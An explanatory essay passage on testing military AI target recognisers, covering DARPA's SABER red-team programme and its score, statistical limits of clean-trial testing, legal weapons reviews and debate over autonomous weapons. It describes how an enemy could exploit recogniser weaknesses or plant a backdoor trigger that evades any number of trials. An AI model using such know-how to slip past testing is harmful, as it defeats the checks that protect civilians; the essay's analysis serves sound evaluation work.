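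The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole machines. It pays for a red team, which plays the enemy and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or under tightly controlled conditions, so the risks to AI systems on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the links that carry the data.

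SABER is due to last 24 months, including two nine-month exercises, the first with a driverless ground vehicle and the second with a drone. Each has four experiments. In Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the red team's score is

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

For the ground vehicle, $P$ is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, measured on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. If attacks slow the vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, $P$ is 0.6. If $T$ and $C$ are also 0.6, the score is 1.67. The goal is to raise the score by 40% by the fourth experiment, which means cutting the weighted average of $P$, $T$ and $C$ from 0.6 to about 0.43.

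The red team could raise the score just by making its attacks quicker and cheaper, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be worth knowing, but a higher score would mainly measure the red team's progress, and a commander couldn't use it to judge how likely the vehicle is to fail in a war.

SABER also excludes language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits it to systems that classify or recognise things, so it won't test many newer decision-support systems. The ground vehicle's task is to reach a destination, and only the drone exercise includes strike missions.

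BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for SABER in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24 months began then, the first exercise would end around March 2027. DARPA doesn't seem to have published results by early December 2026.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a weapon passes every test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

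$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The factor of 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the weapon fails once during those trials, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

These have to be separate trials. Three thousand frames from one flight past one truck are closer to a single trial. At ten flights a day, 3,000 flights take 300 days. Stored pictures are quicker to use, but the army in the example has only 200 pictures of launchers. If the army tested the recogniser on all 200 and it missed none, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1.5%, and there would be no launcher pictures left for training.

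Simulation can supply 3,000 trials in an afternoon, but the bound then applies only to failures in the simulator. It also applies only to the version that the engineers tested. Retraining changes the parameters, so strictly speaking the count of trials returns to zero. Engineers can rerun the old test pictures on a new version within minutes, but if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, those pictures gradually stop being a fair test.

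### Why an enemy can make the bound useless

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of combat conditions. An enemy who looks for weaknesses breaks this assumption. Suppose a recogniser always fails on vehicles under a certain striped tarpaulin, which appears in one test scene in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that the tarpaulin will not appear in 3,000 trials. Testers would then conclude that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the enemy discovers the weakness and covers every launcher with that tarpaulin, the recogniser will fail on all of them.

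The arithmetic was right, but it gave the failure rate when nobody is trying to make the weapon fail. Running 30,000 trials would probably reveal this weakness. It wouldn't reveal a weakness that appears in only one scene in ten million, and the enemy has to find only one weakness.

A backdoor is worse, because the weapon can pass any number of trials in which the trigger doesn't appear. Testers could try to guess the trigger. If it were a grid of 16 black or white squares on a vehicle's roof, it could have 65,536 possible patterns, and a computer checking 1,000 pictures a second would check them all in about a minute. With eight colours, the grid could have about 280 trillion patterns, and checking them would take nearly 9,000 years. A smarter search might succeed sooner, because a model often responds to patterns that only resemble the trigger. But the testers would still have to suspect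 a coloured grid rather than, say, a person with an umbrella.

Red teams are more useful against an adaptive enemy than more random trials, because they search for the worst case. Any weakness they find is a clear result, but if they find none, testers have no formula like $3/n$ for calculating how safe the weapon is, because that depends on how the red team's skill compares with the enemy's.

### Legal reviews and the US directive

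Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify a number of tests or an acceptable error rate. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

For a target recogniser, much of the legal review depends on test results. Lawyers can read the signal library of a weapon like the Harpy and ask about any entry, but they can't tell from a network's parameters what it would do at a road junction full of trucks. They need an error rate, and its reliability depends on how closely the tests match the intended use. Reviewers can therefore limit approval to a specified use, such as attacks on ships in open sea. It is harder to say when retraining creates a new weapon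 that needs another review. If every update counted, a recogniser that changed every six weeks would need about nine reviews a year.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets. Army Recognition reports that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original 2012 version, which listed spoofing, decoys and interference with the supply chain among the causes of failure.

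Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to be public. Yearly reviews would help the directive keep up with the technology, but a single recogniser may change several times between reviews.

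The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A memorandum of 28 September calls for legal reviews within about ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers must use existing test results, and they can give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. One service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

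Sharing results is sensible when data are scarce, because 100 army trials and 200 navy trials give a tighter bound together than either set does alone. But the results can be pooled only if the conditions and the model version match, so pooling depends heavily on whether retraining counts as a material change.

### Whether the limits rule out some weapons

Some people conclude that armies shouldn't use certain weapons. They argue that if nobody can show by testing that a weapon will distinguish a launcher from a bus when an enemy is trying to confuse it, commanders who release it are guessing. The argument is strongest for weapons that choose people or vehicles in populated areas without a human check, because the victims of a wrong guess didn't agree to the risk. Parnas made a similar case against missile defence in 1985. In 2026 Anthropic asked for a contract that would keep its technology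 out of fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the military be allowed to use the technology for any lawful purpose, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

People aren't tested to this standard either, as its critics often point out. No army has shown in 3,000 realistic trials that its gunners misidentify fewer than one vehicle in 1,000. It is fairer to compare the weapon with the soldiers it would replace than to demand near-perfection, but someone still has to measure how both perform against the same deceptions.

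Others think narrow tasks, human checks and fast updates make the risks manageable, and Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view. They compare AI with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed and responded faster. They think an attack of the kind they studied works only once if the defender discovers it, because it is easy to retrain a model against a known example.

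Narrow tasks help because there are fewer conditions to test and mistakes often do less harm. If a navy can accept that an interceptor misses 3% of attack drones over open water, about 100 trials without a miss are enough. Operators also learn of a miss within minutes, so the next update can include it.

Human checks may also reduce the number of clean trials needed, but only if operators can be tested on staged mistakes. Suppose 300 clean trials show that a recogniser wrongly flags less than 1% of civilian vehicles, and 30 more show that operators approve less than 10% of its wrong flags. Together, these 330 trials suggest that fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 would be wrongly flagged and approved, which would otherwise take 3,000 trials to show. But at a 1% error rate, collecting 30 of the recogniser's real mistakes to test the operators on would itself take about 3,000 trials.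 Staging the mistakes avoids this, although staged ones may be easier to spot. The calculation also fails if the same disguise fools both the recogniser and the operator.

Some current tests keep a human check. In October 2026 DARPA sent four driverless vehicles across a range in Kentucky, where they moved and detected targets on their own but couldn't fire until an operator approved, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports. The check may not be permanent, because American targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon says a human is always involved in critical decisions.

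A military can't rely on retraining a recogniser quickly unless somebody is watching for failures. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

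Each view seems right for a different kind of weapon. The interceptor over open water has a narrow task, and its operators can see most of its failures and send it updates. A long-range munition that searches for hidden launchers on the first night of a war may have no radio link that would let a human check its choice of target. Its makers have probably never recorded the enemy's wartime behaviour, and a later update cannot undo a mistaken strike on a civilian vehicle such as a bus.
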